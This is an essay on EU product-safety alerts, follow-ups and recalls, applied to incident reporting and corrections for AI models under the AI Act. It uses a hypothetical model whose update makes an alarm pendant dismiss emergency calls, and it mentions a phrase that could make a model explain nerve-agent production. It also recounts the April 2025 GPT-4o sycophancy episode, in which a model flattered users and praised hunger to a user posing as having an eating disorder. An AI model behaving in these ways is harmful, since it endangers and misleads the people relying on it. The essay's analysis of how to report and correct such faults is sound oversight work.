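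The case for keeping the system prompt confidential is stronger, because it may contain trade secrets and can show people how to get round the safeguards. The recordings contain the voices of people who may be ill. A list of customers would reveal business relationships and might cast suspicion on products that don't have the fault, so the authority should name each product only after checking it. The engineer's name can stay with the authority that received her report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the anonymity of reporters as one of seven basic choices in designing a scheme.

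The number of people exposed should be public even when it is only an estimate, although Safety Gate reserves the equivalent figure for authorities.

Some AI faults would need a more guarded description. Publishing that a charger gives electric shocks doesn't help anyone hurt people, but if a phrase made Tern 2 explain how to produce a nerve agent, an alert that quoted it would help people misuse the model. The public version should name the model, the affected versions and the general type of harm, and only authorities and the companies that have to fix the fault should receive the exact phrase. The phrase becomes harmless on a hosted model once the developer has blocked it, but it may work for years in downloaded copies, so it might have to stay confidential for as long as people use them.

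The code of practice already divides reports by stage. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence and the response. The root cause and any related patterns, such as near misses, can come later, and the provider must note in the report what it doesn't yet know. Safety Gate also publishes early and allows corrections, but Purves and Echikson found that many incomplete alerts never seemed to be updated, so a promise to add details later needs a deadline. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems includes the expected date of the next report. A public alert could show such a date beside every open field and mark the field overdue if the date passes.

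## Following up an alert in other countries

An alert protects people in other countries only if somebody there looks for the product. Germany, Estonia and Slovenia reported finding the baby soother with too much bisphenol A, but no other country had reported finding the Italian perfume when its alert came out. The perfume is more typical, since at least 64% of the 2024 alerts, excluding those for vehicles, had received no report from any other country by the end of that year.

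### What a follow-up notification records

After an alert, authorities in the other 29 countries have to search their own markets and report the result in a follow-up notification. According to the European Commission, the notification covers any further measures they took and anything they learned about distribution channels and affected batches.

Under rules that the European Commission (2024) adopted, national contact points make sure that other countries' alerts reach the authorities in their own country, including those at the external borders. Before they submit a new alert, they check whether another country has already notified the product, and if so they send a follow-up instead. A product that ten countries find should therefore appear as one alert and nine follow-ups. If an authority asks an online marketplace to take down a product already in the system, that also counts as a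 follow-up.

A country that looks for a product and finds nothing is supposed to report this too, but few can be doing so. If all 29 other countries had replied to each of the 4,137 alerts in 2024, there would have been about 120,000 follow-ups. There were 4,279, less than 4% of that, and they reported 3,843 further measures, so most follow-ups probably concerned products that an authority had found. When a country doesn't reply, its inspectors may have searched and found nothing, or nobody may have searched.

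### Why most follow-ups are about vehicles

The Commission publishes each product group's share of alerts and of follow-ups for 2024. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives approximate numbers:

| Product | Alerts | Follow-ups | Follow-ups per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 370 (9%) | 2,950 (69%) | 8 |
| Toys | 620 (15%) | 300 (7%) | 0.5 |
| Electrical appliances | 410 (10%) | 210 (5%) | 0.5 |
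| Everything else, including cosmetics | 2,730 (66%) | 810 (19%) | 0.3 |
| All products except vehicles | 3,770 (91%) | 1,330 (31%) | 0.35 |

Rounding in the published shares makes little difference, since the true figure for vehicles is still between about 7.5 and 8.5 follow-ups per alert. Timing matters slightly more, because some follow-ups in 2024 were to alerts from earlier years, when there were fewer alerts. Dividing the 2024 follow-ups by the 2023 alerts gives 7.2 for vehicles and 0.44 for everything else.

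A harder problem is that some products are sold in only one country. If an importer sold a perfume only in Milan, a search in Portugal would not produce a follow-up. There seems to be no published count of such products, so 0.35 can't be read as a success rate. But even if half of the products other than vehicles had been sold in only one country, the other half would have averaged only 0.7 follow-ups each, less than a tenth of the figure for vehicles.

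The European Commission attributes vehicles' large share of follow-ups to the sector's well-organised alert system and the wide variety of car types across Europe. The alert system is the more convincing explanation, since a wider variety of cars should lead to more alerts, not more follow-ups to each one. Every car has an identification number and a registered owner, and the manufacturer knows where it shipped an affected batch. When it recalls a model, its importers in other countries can start the same recall, and the authorities there can report it without searching for anything. Many vehicle follow-ups probably record recalls that were already under way.

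A product can be easy to describe and still get few follow-ups, as a rough calculation for cosmetics shows. In the 2020 grading of alerts, cosmetics scored well above average for completeness. Yet even if all 810 follow-ups in the "everything else" row had been about cosmetics, each cosmetics alert would have averaged only about 0.55 follow-ups. Besides being easy to describe, cars come with records of where each one went, and most countries have a company that can act on those records.

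This doesn't prove that traceability is the main cause, because popular cars are also sold in almost every country, unlike many perfumes. It would be fairer to compare cars with, say, dishwashers from a large brand, because these are also widely sold but have no register of owners. Researchers could do this using the public summaries, which list the countries that found each product.

The total number of follow-ups rose 35% to 5,794 in 2025, while alerts rose 13%, so the average went from 1.03 follow-ups per alert to 1.24. The European Commission's summary of the year doesn't break down follow-ups by product. If the whole increase came from products other than vehicles, those products averaged about 0.7 follow-ups per alert, twice as many as the year before. If it came mainly from car recalls, little has changed for toys and chargers. The Commission must have the breakdown by product and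 should publish it every year.

### Why other countries often start late

More than half of the authorities that gave Alleweldt and colleagues an average reporting time said they took over two weeks to report a product after detecting it. Officials and companies still mostly considered the system effective, but the evaluation listed these delays among the problems that impede it.

Suppose an authority takes three weeks to report a dangerous charger and the Commission uses its full four working days to check the alert. Other countries then start looking for the charger almost four weeks after the authority discovered the danger. By then, a trader who ships 500 of the chargers abroad each week will have sent out nearly 2,000 more.

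They will also be hard to find at the border. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that customs checked 82 of every million imports in 2024, down from 203 in 2022. Checks have not kept up with low-value shipments into the EU, which rose from 1.4 billion in 2022 to about 5.8 billion in 2025. If 10,000 parcels containing the charger arrived in a year and customs picked parcels at random, officers would on average open fewer than one of them. An alert should help them choose better, but only if the customs declaration makes clear what is in the parcel.

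### Products that return after an alert

According to the European Commission, its web crawler checked more than 1.6 million websites in 2025 and found over 20,800 products that were still on sale, or back on sale, despite an alert. That is over three times the number of follow-ups that year. Either many follow-ups covered several finds at once, or most finds never led to a follow-up. The rules on EUR-Lex require the contact points to promote the crawler and the follow-up of its relevant results, but someone still has to review the results and ask for each listing to be removed.

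Taking down a listing may not help for long. When authorities checked online marketplaces in 2025, they found 16 offers of products that were already in Safety Gate. Ashton adds that in six cases, products came back after a very large platform had removed them. These numbers are small, but years earlier authorities had also told Alleweldt and colleagues that recalled products were reappearing online.

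One cause is that platforms often act against a shop rather than the seller behind it. In November 2026 the Commission reached this preliminary finding about Temu, a Chinese online marketplace that it had already fined €200 million in May. Soares (2026), in *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny*, explains that sellers could carry on through their other storefronts. Temu disagrees with the findings and points to its spending on compliance. If the Commission is right, even perfect alerts to Temu would not stop these sellers from trading. Marketplaces should have to report which seller was behind a removed listing and what else that seller offers, so that authorities can act against the seller.

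### Cooperation with countries outside the EU

In 2025, 2,006 of the 4,671 alerts (43%) concerned products from China. In 2024 the share was about 40%, or 61% with cosmetics left out.

The European Commission has worked since 2006 with the Chinese product safety authorities, which follow up on alerts about Chinese products and report back on what they did. In September 2023 the two sides signed an action plan under which China reports within 21 days any action against dangerous products sold online. Since 2019 the EU has also paid for a programme that teaches Chinese companies its safety rules.

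This cooperation could achieve more than inspections in Europe, because Chinese officials can visit the factory. But the Commission's report on 2024 has no figures on how many alerts led to action in China, or how often the reports arrived within the 21 days. The number of alerts doesn't show whether the cooperation works either, because far more parcels are arriving than a few years ago. The Commission could publish a table with the number of cases it sent, the number that China answered in time and the number in which production stopped.

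The EU cooperates with other countries mostly by exchanging information. Safety Gate and RADAR, Canada's database, exchange data regularly under the EU's trade agreement with Canada. The EU has only an informal dialogue with the United States. Safety Gate also supplies many of the entries in the OECD's public portal of recalls from around the world.

The United States and China matter most for AI because most of the leading developers are there. There appears to be no agreement requiring either country to act on an AI incident reported in Europe, or to answer by a set date. The AI Act's provision for sharing confidential information with other countries is a start, but the arrangement with China on dangerous products goes further because it includes a deadline.

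### The delayed European Product Act

The EU planned to address several of these problems in the European Product Act. The Commission was due to present it on 6 October 2026, according to Kroet (2026), but by late November had delayed it. No new date seems to be public. Parliament and the member states will still have to negotiate the proposal, so the new rules are unlikely to apply soon.

Tanti (2026), in *Online shopping shake-up*, reports that under the September draft, a platform notified of an illegal product would have to remove it and prevent it from reappearing. A platform that failed to do so could, in some circumstances, become legally responsible for the product. Every imported product would need a company in the EU that is responsible for it. Marketplaces would have to check that the product has a digital passport (a record of its identity and compliance) or another record that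 identifies the manufacturer. Kroet adds that customs would get new digital tools to identify imports that break the rules.

The duty to keep products from reappearing looks the most useful of these. At present, authorities in thirty countries work through what the crawler finds and ask for removals, while the platform has the listings, photographs and sellers' accounts in one place. The platform can check a new listing against everything it has removed far more easily than an inspector can.

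The Commission's consultation also raised the possibility of an EU market surveillance authority for products, because national enforcement is uneven and sometimes weak (Inside Energy and Environment, *A Product Market Surveillance Authority for the European Union*, 2026). France has called for one. BEUC (2026) wants stronger enforcement at EU level because unsafe products increasingly circulate in several countries. Orgalim and BusinessEurope, two industry associations, support an EU authority but warn that it should not try to do all the work of the national authorities, which know their own markets better. Tanti's account of the draft mentions stronger enforcement at EU level, but not a new authority.

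There is less evidence for any of this than there should be. Ashton points out that the Commission had scheduled its evaluation of the present market surveillance law for the last quarter of 2026, after the date it had set for proposing a new law. The proposal has since been delayed, so the Commission now has a chance to read the evaluation first.

### The route of an AI incident report

Suppose a wearer of the alarm pendant that relies on the language model Tern 2 dies in Austria in 2028 because the system dismissed the call. The pendant company must report the death to the Austrian market surveillance authority, because the incident happened there. Under Article 73, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If an incident involves a breach of fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect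 those rights.

The Austrian authority must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. For this duty, Article 73 refers to Article 20 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, describes Article 20 as the provision on the rapid exchange of information through what is now Safety Gate. On paper, a report about an AI system therefore goes through the same network as an alert about a perfume. The AI Act also provides that "product" in the 2019 law includes AI systems, so the law covers them even though they are not physical objects.

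Article 20 still fits poorly with Article 73, because it deals with measures against products that present a serious risk, while Article 73 requires a notification even if there is no measure. The closest category in the European Commission's draft rules for Safety Gate is the "notification for information", which covers a measure that an authority is still planning. An Austrian official who has no measure in mind yet would have no obvious category to choose. Discrimination is also difficult to classify. If a recruitment system unlawfully rejects applicants, an official can't grade the harm on a scale from first aid to death.

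If the Commission treats the report as an ordinary alert, all the other countries receive it and have to look for the pendant. If the report stays with the Commission, nothing in Article 73 requires anyone to pass it on. Article 79 partly fills this gap. If a national authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the rules outside that authority's country as well, it must inform the other countries, and they must report what they do in response. This is close to a follow-up notification, but the authority has to evaluate the system first.

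Even the direct route is slow. The pendant company has up to ten days to report the death, and the Commission may need another four working days if it checks the notification like any other alert. Authorities in Germany or Spain could hear of the death about two weeks after the company did, and for a serious injury it could take three weeks. Nobody knows yet how the route works in practice, because Article 73 applies to almost no systems so far. Meanwhile, the Commission should decide which form and category authorities should use, and state in its guidance that every notification goes to all the other countries.

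#### Where the AI Office takes over

If Norrland, the developer of Tern 2, had also made the pendant, the report would normally go to the AI Office instead of the Austrian authority. Because two different companies made them, Austria supervises the pendant and the AI Office supervises Tern 2. If Tern 2 counts as a model with systemic risk, Norrland reports the death to the AI Office separately.

Two reports about one death could then reach different parts of the Commission. Its department for justice and consumers runs Safety Gate, while the AI Office belongs to the department for digital technology. Somebody has to notice that both reports concern the same death, which will be difficult if the pendant report doesn't name Tern 2. The simplest remedy is to send every Article 73 notification to the AI Office automatically, even when a national authority remains in charge.

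The Austrian authority may also need information that only Norrland has, such as what changed in the February version. If it can't get this itself, Article 75 of the AI Act lets it ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Thirty days is much too long when the same model is answering emergency calls in other countries.

#### Providers outside the EU

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a system or model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If the pendant company were in Canada, it would still have to report to Austria. Providers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU whom authorities can contact. This duty already applies to providers of general-purpose models, except open-source models without systemic risk. It will apply to high-risk systems when the postponed rules take effect.

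Product law has a similar requirement, and sellers often fail to meet it. Ashton reports that only 68% of the online offers checked in 2025 properly named a responsible person in the EU, though the figure was 81% for very large platforms. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's lawmakers, has called for minimum quality criteria for representatives and a public database of them. Both would make sense for AI too, since an authority that has just learned of a death shouldn't have to spend a day looking for the right address.

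A representative can answer letters and hand over documents, but only the provider can change a hosted model. Large developers don't want to lose their European customers, so they will probably cooperate. A small provider with no staff or assets in the EU may not. The Austrian authority could then order European shops to stop selling the pendant, as product authorities do when they can't reach a manufacturer abroad. It could do little for people who had ordered it directly from the provider's website.

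### What a single supervisor can take over

Most of the work after a product alert comes from having to deal with separate objects in each country, such as chargers in Lisbon and Vienna. A fault in a hosted model is in one place. If Norrland switches all its customers back to the January version, the correction reaches both cities within minutes of each other, and inspectors don't have to search for anything. The AI Office can also assess the danger once for everybody, so thirty authorities don't repeat the same tests or wait for one another to pay for them.

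The AI Office could use Norrland's customer list to trace the companies using a model, much as sales records are used to trace cars in a recall. Users of a hosted model are easier to trace than buyers of a perfume, since the provider knows which companies have accounts and which version each of them uses. But if customers buy access through a reseller, Norrland may know only the reseller. Providers should therefore have to make resellers keep lists of their own customers and pass warnings on to them. There may be no list of users for weights that anyone can download.

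National authorities would still have to establish what happened to the person in Austria, which means speaking in German to the family, the ambulance service and the hospital. They would also have to check that the pendant works properly after the change, since a product the company has adjusted to the February version may fail in new ways with the January one. Users would also need a warning in their own language from a body they have heard of.

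A single supervisor also removes the safeguard of having several authorities able to check the same product. If Greece overlooks a dangerous toy, Germany may find it, and a country that receives an alert may investigate and disagree with the first country's assessment. But if the AI Office wrongly decides that Tern 2 is safe, no other European body has the same powers over the model. National authorities should be able to send the AI Office their own evidence about a model and get a reasoned answer by a fixed date.

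The AI Office should also ask the other countries to reply to every alert, even if the reply is "searched and found nothing" or "did not search". With 50 AI alerts a year, this would mean 1,450 replies, most of them a single line, and the AI Office would know which countries had not searched. Requiring the same for product alerts would be a great burden, because it would mean about 120,000 replies a year.

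## Recalling products that people already own

Even if authorities find a dangerous heater in every country that sells it, most of the heaters may stay in people's homes. About half of all alerts involved a recall, and companies generally recovered only a small share of the products, according to the European Commission's 2021 guide for companies and authorities, *Recall process from A to Z*. Some owners never hear of the recall, and some who do hear of it don't respond.

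### What a response rate measures

The recall response rate is the share of recalled units that people return, repair, disable or destroy. It is hard to calculate because companies usually know only how many units they sold and how many came back.

Suppose a company recalls 10,000 electric heaters that it sold over eight years. Owners send back 1,000, so the company reports a response rate of 10%. But people had already thrown away 4,000 of the heaters before the recall, and another 500 owners threw theirs away after reading the notice, without telling anyone. Only 6,000 heaters were still in use when the recall began, and the recall dealt with 1,500 of them, so the true rate is 25%.

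*Measuring and maximising the impact of product recalls globally* (Gupta, 2018) summarises an OECD workshop that discussed this problem. Many countries measure a recall against the number of units sold, even if the company sold them years before and many may no longer exist. Resale makes the count harder still, because the recall letter goes to the first buyer when someone else has the product. If buyers never registered, the company can't ask a sample of them whether they still own one.

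The fullest European research is the European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to improve the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021). Many interviewees said that companies rarely monitor response rates. In the study's technical annex, the Commission cites average return rates of 49% for Australia, under 10% for France and 100% for Costa Rica. A 100% return rate is unlikely, so these countries are probably counting different things.

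Denmark's authority expects higher return rates for more expensive products. It considers a rate of 10% good for products under €25, because people throw many of them away. It expects about 50% for products between €25 and €400, and more for those above €400.

An Australian interviewee described recalls in which house fires and burns continued even with response rates of around 97%. If a company sold a million units, that rate would leave up to 30,000 in use.

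### How many products come back

The best figures come from the United States, where companies report their results to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) at the end of a recall. The annex gives average rates from 865 of these reports, on recalls between 2013 and 2016:

| Product | Share of units returned |
|---|---|
| Personal care | 29.5% |
| Home appliances and maintenance | 12.1% |
| Child products | 8.9% |
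| Toys | 3.6% |
| Electronics | 3.5% |
| Clothing | 2.6% |
| Home furnishings | 1.9% |

Price explains part of the variation. Other CPSC figures show return rates of around 5% for products under $20 and over 30% for products above $5,000. Cars have a higher return rate than anything in the table. The annex uses 67%, based on replies from seven companies, and American road safety data give the same average.

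At the OECD workshop, a CPSC official gave a much higher average return rate for the United States, 65%. If the table is correct, that can't be the rate for products in people's homes. It probably includes stock that companies took back from warehouses and shops, which is far easier to recover.

The usual British estimate is that recalls of electrical goods rarely recover more than 10% to 20% of the units. The safety charity Electrical Safety First gives this range in *Consumer Voices on Product Recall* (2014), but its own survey did not measure it. *Insights into product recall effectiveness* (2020), by researchers at the UK's business department (BEIS), repeats the range but cites the charity and a 2009 newsletter article, so it doesn't confirm the estimate independently. The American figure for home appliances falls within the range, so the estimate is believable as a rough guide.

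Some recalls recover almost every item. Kantar's *Historical Product Recall Case Study Research* (2021), which the UK government commissioned, describes a small electrical item with a 95% return rate, a tumble dryer with about 98% and a truck with over 99%. Kantar chose these cases because experts considered them successful, so they show what is possible rather than typical. The retailer of the small electrical item emailed all its customers, whether or not they had agreed to receive emails. The retailer of the tumble dryer had collected contact details when it sold the machines.

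Samsung had an even more direct way to reach owners when it recalled 4.6 million Galaxy Note7 phones because their batteries could catch fire. It sent more than 23 million alerts, many to the phones themselves, and then a software update that stopped the batteries from charging. Airlines also refused to carry the phones. Gupta reports that 90% came back within four months and a further 7% within seven. By then owners had little reason to keep the phone, whereas a recalled toy works as well as before.

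### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest that people respond to recalls far more often than company records do:

| What the researchers asked or counted | Result |
|---|---|
| UK online panel: complied with past recalls of large appliances | 95% |
| Ten EU countries: would contact the company if a product were recalled | 85% |
| Ten EU countries: did contact the company when it recalled a product they owned | 50% |
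| Ten EU countries: gave up an imaginary product in an experiment, after a personal email | 13.5% |
| United States: home appliances returned, according to companies | 12.1% |

The 85% and the 50% come from the same survey, but the 85% is of 8,866 people who imagined a recall, while the 50% is of 1,147 who remembered a real one. Of those 1,147, another 13% said they had thrown the product away, 24% had kept using it with extra caution, and 13% had done nothing. These answers probably overstate how well recalls work, because the survey could not count owners who never heard that their product was dangerous.

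The British 95% has the same weakness. BEIS adds that people who join an online panel and complete a survey about recalls may be more interested in recalls than most people. Respondents rated themselves much more likely than other people to respond to a recall, which can't be true of everybody.

The European Commission cites an earlier survey, the Publications Office of the EU's 2019 *Survey on consumer behaviour and product recalls effectiveness*, which found that one in three consumers keeps using a dangerous product even after seeing the recall notice. In the later survey, a similar share (37%) took no action or kept using the product with caution. Most people in the 2019 survey had learned of recalls from traditional media such as television and newspapers, though they said they would rather hear from the company directly.

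In the later survey, 153 people explained why they had ignored a recall. A quarter said the product was cheap, 21% said that responding took too much time or effort, and 20% saw no risk in continuing to use it. Some consumers misunderstand the risk. Almost a quarter of British consumers told Electrical Safety First that a recalled product would stop working if it had a fault, so they may assume that a heater is safe because it still works.

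### Following a recall from the message to the return

For a recall to succeed, a message must reach owners, and they must notice it, understand that it concerns their product, and act. Some owners drop out at each step, and multiplying together the shares who continue from each one gives the response rate.

The Commission's study measured most of this in an online experiment with 10,013 people in ten EU countries in autumn 2020. While participants answered questions about a product they supposedly owned, such as a washing machine, a sweater or a toy, a recall message appeared as either an email or a banner advertisement. Those who clicked on it saw the full notice, either a personal email or a general announcement, and could continue or stop. Those who continued could return the product, throw it away or keep it.

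| Step | Direct message | General notice |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the message | 25% | 17% |
| Went on after seeing the full notice, of those who clicked | 72% | 31% |
| Gave up the product, of those who went on | about 75% | about 61% |
| Gave up the product, of all participants | 13.5% | 3.2% |

The third row is calculated from the others. Direct contact made people about four times as likely to give up the product, and most of the gain came after they had clicked. A German focus group participant found a general notice less convincing because it showed "only a coffee maker that looks like mine". The second step measures more than understanding, because some people may have understood the notice and not cared.

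The experiment doesn't test whether a recall notice reaches owners, since every participant received a message. Real companies don't know who all their customers are. Suppose that 10,000 recalled heaters are still in use, each with a different owner, and that a general campaign reaches 60% of the people it is aimed at. The 60% is an assumption, and the other rates come from the experiment. The company might have no contact details, details for 3,300 owners (about the share of people who register electrical appliances), or details for 9,500. It writes directly to everyone it can and relies on the general campaign for the rest.

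| Owners who | No contact details | Details for 3,300 | Details for 9,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| receive a message | 6,000 | 7,320 | 9,800 |
| notice it and click | 1,020 | 1,508 | 2,426 |
| go on after seeing the notice | 316 | 806 | 1,726 |
| give up the heater | 192 | 574 | 1,292 |

The response rate is about 2% when the company has no owners' contact details, 6% when it has them for a third of owners, and 13% when it has them for nearly all owners. In the middle column, 446 of the 574 heaters come from the 3,300 owners whom the company can contact, and only 128 come from the other 6,700.

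These rates are not a forecast for a real recall, because the participants had no real heater that could catch fire, had no refund to collect, and received only one message. A company can send reminders. If three direct messages each persuaded 13.5% of the owners who still had the heater, 35% would give it up in total. That estimate is optimistic, because people who ignored the first message are more likely to ignore the next.

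In real recalls in the United States, 50% of products were returned or repaired when companies could contact at least 95% of buyers directly, compared with 6% when companies relied on a press release. Part of this difference probably has other causes, since a company that knows nearly all its buyers is likely to sell more expensive products. The experiment avoids this problem by comparing the two kinds of message for the same products. Together, the experiment and the recall data are good evidence that direct contact works, but they don't show how much it adds in a real recall.

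### What unreturned products cost

The Commission's study estimated that injuries from recalled products still in people's hands cost the EU about €378 million in 2019. For toys, the researchers started with the 162 recall alerts that countries sent that year and assumed an average of 8,553 toys per alert. They used a return rate of 3.6% and assumed that 0.5% of the remaining toys would injure somebody, at an average cost of €3,244 per injury for treatment, lost work and lost quality of life. That gives 6,678 injuries costing about €21.7 million.

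The main weakness of the €378 million estimate is the 0.5% probability, which the researchers applied to every kind of product because they had no data on how often recalled products hurt people. A probability of 0.01% lowers the total to €7.5 million, and 1% raises it to €757 million, so the estimate should be quoted with that range. The calculation also counts products that owners threw away as still in use.

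The researchers also estimated that contacting owners directly would have saved about €73 million in 2019. Two thirds of that saving comes from motor vehicles, although car makers already do this. Without vehicles, the estimate is about €24 million, with the same uncertainty about injuries.

### Finding the owners

Companies could reach more owners if more people registered their products. In the ten-country survey, 53% of people had registered cars and motorcycles, 37% communication devices and 33% electrical appliances. Only a third of the 4,164 British adults whom Electrical Safety First surveyed always filled in registration forms for electrical products, and 35% worried that companies would use their details for marketing. Only one of the 17 online registration forms the charity looked at mentioned safety as a reason to register. In the survey, 70% of people said they would be more inclined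 to register if they knew companies used the forms to contact them about recalls. The real effect would probably be smaller, since people don't always do what they say they would.

In the Commission's second experiment, people were more likely to register a product when the company invited them during the purchase than afterwards. Among those who started, 87% finished if the company had already filled in the form, 72% if they had to enter details of the product, and 63% if they also had to enter details of the purchase. A shop that fills in the form at the till would therefore probably get more registrations than one that leaves a card in the box.

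Companies can also find buyers' addresses in records other than product registrations. When the British pharmacy chain Boots recalled a walking stick in 2002, it identified 43% of the buyers from its loyalty card records. Online shops know where they delivered a product, and banks know who paid for it. But Kantar found that companies were unsure how far data protection law allowed them to use such records for a recall. The buyer named in these records may also have given the product away or sold it.

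### The recall rules now in force

The old General Product Safety Directive could require a company to recall a dangerous product, but it had no detailed rules on how to carry out the recall. The European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to maximise the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021), a summary of the same research, recommended several such rules. The General Product Safety Regulation includes the most important ones.

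#### Direct contact

Companies and online marketplaces must directly notify every affected consumer they can identify, without undue delay. If they hold customers' personal data, they must use it to do so, which removes much of the doubt that Kantar found. A company with a loyalty scheme or registration system must also let customers leave separate contact details that it may use only for safety messages. If a company can't reach everyone directly, it must spread the notice through other channels, such as its website, social media and shops.

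The evidence for this rule is the strongest, but its effect depends on how many customers' addresses companies have, so it does little for someone who paid cash for a toy at a market.

#### A standard notice in plain words

A written notice must have the headline "Product safety recall". It must show the product, explain how to identify it, describe the danger and the remedies, and tell owners to stop using the product immediately. The company may not play down the risk by using words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or by pointing out that nobody has reported an accident. Such language used to be common. Of the 55 recalls the Commission's researchers examined, 27 had notices with terms like "voluntary" or "precautionary", and 20 had notices that described the danger as limited to rare cases or specific conditions.

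There is less evidence that better wording brings more products back. BEIS showed 3,024 people one of four versions of a recall notice for an imaginary washer-dryer. The versions were a plain control, one with a picture of the danger, one with clear instructions, and one that told readers the recall probably affected them. In each group, between 39% and 44% of people asked for more information about recalls, and the differences between groups were not significant. People who saw the clear instructions predicted that they would respond sooner, and those who saw the picture felt more distressed.

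In a second test, half the participants read a short notice that described the recall as voluntary. They rated the product as slightly less dangerous than the others did (by at most 0.18 points on a five-point scale), but were about as likely to think they had to act. In the ten-country experiment, direct contact was the only change that had a statistically significant effect on whether people took part in the recall.

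The rule still makes sense, because a plain notice costs a company almost nothing and the word "voluntary" can only weaken the message. But a company that can't find its customers should expect little improvement from rewriting its notice.

#### A choice of remedies

The remedy must be free and prompt, whether the consumer chooses a repair, a replacement or a refund. Consumers don't pay to return the product, and the company must collect anything too large to carry. If the company takes too long to repair or replace the product, the consumer is entitled to a refund.

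These rules address effort, which was among the main reasons people gave for ignoring a recall. In the Commission's focus groups, people tended to prefer a refund, especially for small products, and one Irish participant would not have trusted a repaired appliance. But a substantial number said they would probably not respond to any recall message. No study reviewed here tested whether offering a choice of two remedies brings back more products than offering a single good one.

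#### Whether the rules work

There appears to be no published evidence yet that response rates have risen under the Regulation. The research from 2021 supports some of the rules, but it predates them, so it can't show how well companies follow them. The Commission must evaluate the Regulation by December 2029.

It will be hard to find a baseline for that evaluation, because few companies measured their response rates before the rules changed. The Commission could start by collecting the same figures for every recall: how many units the company sold, how many it estimates are still in use, how many owners it contacted directly, and how many units people returned, repaired or threw away. It should publish these figures by type of product, since otherwise a year with many car recalls would look like an improvement.

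Companies could also test their notices during real recalls. BEIS considered this difficult, but a company with 9,500 addresses could send one version of a notice to half of the owners, chosen at random, and another version to the rest on the same day. Nobody would wait longer for a warning, and the company could then use the more effective version when it sends reminders.

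## Correcting or withdrawing a model its provider still hosts

A product recall works only if the owners hear about it and act, and for cheap products most of them don't. A provider can correct a hosted model without that step. If Norrland AI moves Tern 2 back to its January version, the alarm pendants use that version on the next call. The wearers don't have to do anything, or even know there was a fault.

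Somebody still has to notice the fault and convince the provider that it is serious. Some customers choose a dated version that doesn't change, so Norrland has to retire the February version as well as change what the name "Tern 2" points to. Large partners sometimes run a model on their own computers under contract, and Norrland would have to make them switch too. Norrland has no control over copies that anyone can download.

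### From a new instruction to permanent removal

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) found very little public work on what developers should do if a released model turns out to be dangerous. They proposed that developers prepare ways to restrict a model quickly, for some or all of its users and functions. Their list runs from blocking single accounts to destroying the model. The table arranges the main options roughly by severity. It adds changing the model's instructions, which their list leaves out, and returning to an earlier version, which they discuss mainly as a fallback for customers.

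| Response | What it can fix | Main cost | Effect on the pendant's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt or filter the answers | A bad tone, or a known kind of dangerous answer | The fault stays in the weights, and filters also block harmless answers | Small: deleting the line about drunk callers hardly helped |
| Block some users or limit how much they can use | Misuse by a few accounts or on a large scale | Innocent customers get less service | None, because no user is doing anything wrong |
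| Switch off a function or forbid a use | Harm that depends on one tool or setting | Customers lose that function | Large, if a person decides on every call |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that came with an update | The update's improvements go too | Large: 8 of 400 calls dismissed, but prank calls become a problem again |
| Suspend the model | Faults that nobody understands yet | Every product built on the model stops | The pendant dismisses nobody, but can't call an ambulance without a backup |
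| Remove the model permanently | Faults that nobody can fix | Customers must rebuild their products | The same, until the company finds another model |

When lives are at risk, it is safer for a provider to start with a response that clearly works and relax it later than to start at the top and work down. If Norrland changed the instruction first and waited a week for results, the pendant would fail to respond to many people who had strokes that week.

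The options can also be combined. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could cut off most customers but keep serving an approved list of those who can't do without the model, such as emergency services. Who is on the list has to depend on the problem. Keeping emergency services on it makes sense if criminals are misusing the model, but would be wrong for Tern 2, whose fault is dangerous only where the model handles emergency calls.

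How quickly a provider can shut down a model depends partly on who is allowed to order it. In one scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a model begins to misbehave at one in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. A few hours later, while the chief executive is asleep, the head of the security team shuts the model down without needing further permission. O'Brien and colleagues also warn against setting such limits too low, because false alarms interrupt customers needlessly and lead staff to ignore later alarms.

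Later work has changed the options little but has proposed measures to support them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats corrections as one of several layers of defence and calls for thresholds for action and continuous logging to support them. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a clearer trigger. Before release, a developer would have to make a case that its model is safe for national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours.

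Companies have adopted parts of this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' policies and lists conditions for halting deployment among the common elements. These conditions concern dangerous capabilities that emerge too early, so they might not cover an ordinary fault like the pendant's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it has response plans for AI safety incidents, with staff on call and thresholds for escalation. The institute found no information about a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

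### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a provider returning to an earlier version of a model is that of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines praising hunger.

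| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before release | Some expert testers find that the model feels slightly off, but other tests look good |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | It starts to restore the earlier version |
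| Tuesday 29 April | The switch is complete, and OpenAI publishes a first statement |
| Friday 2 May | It publishes a longer account |

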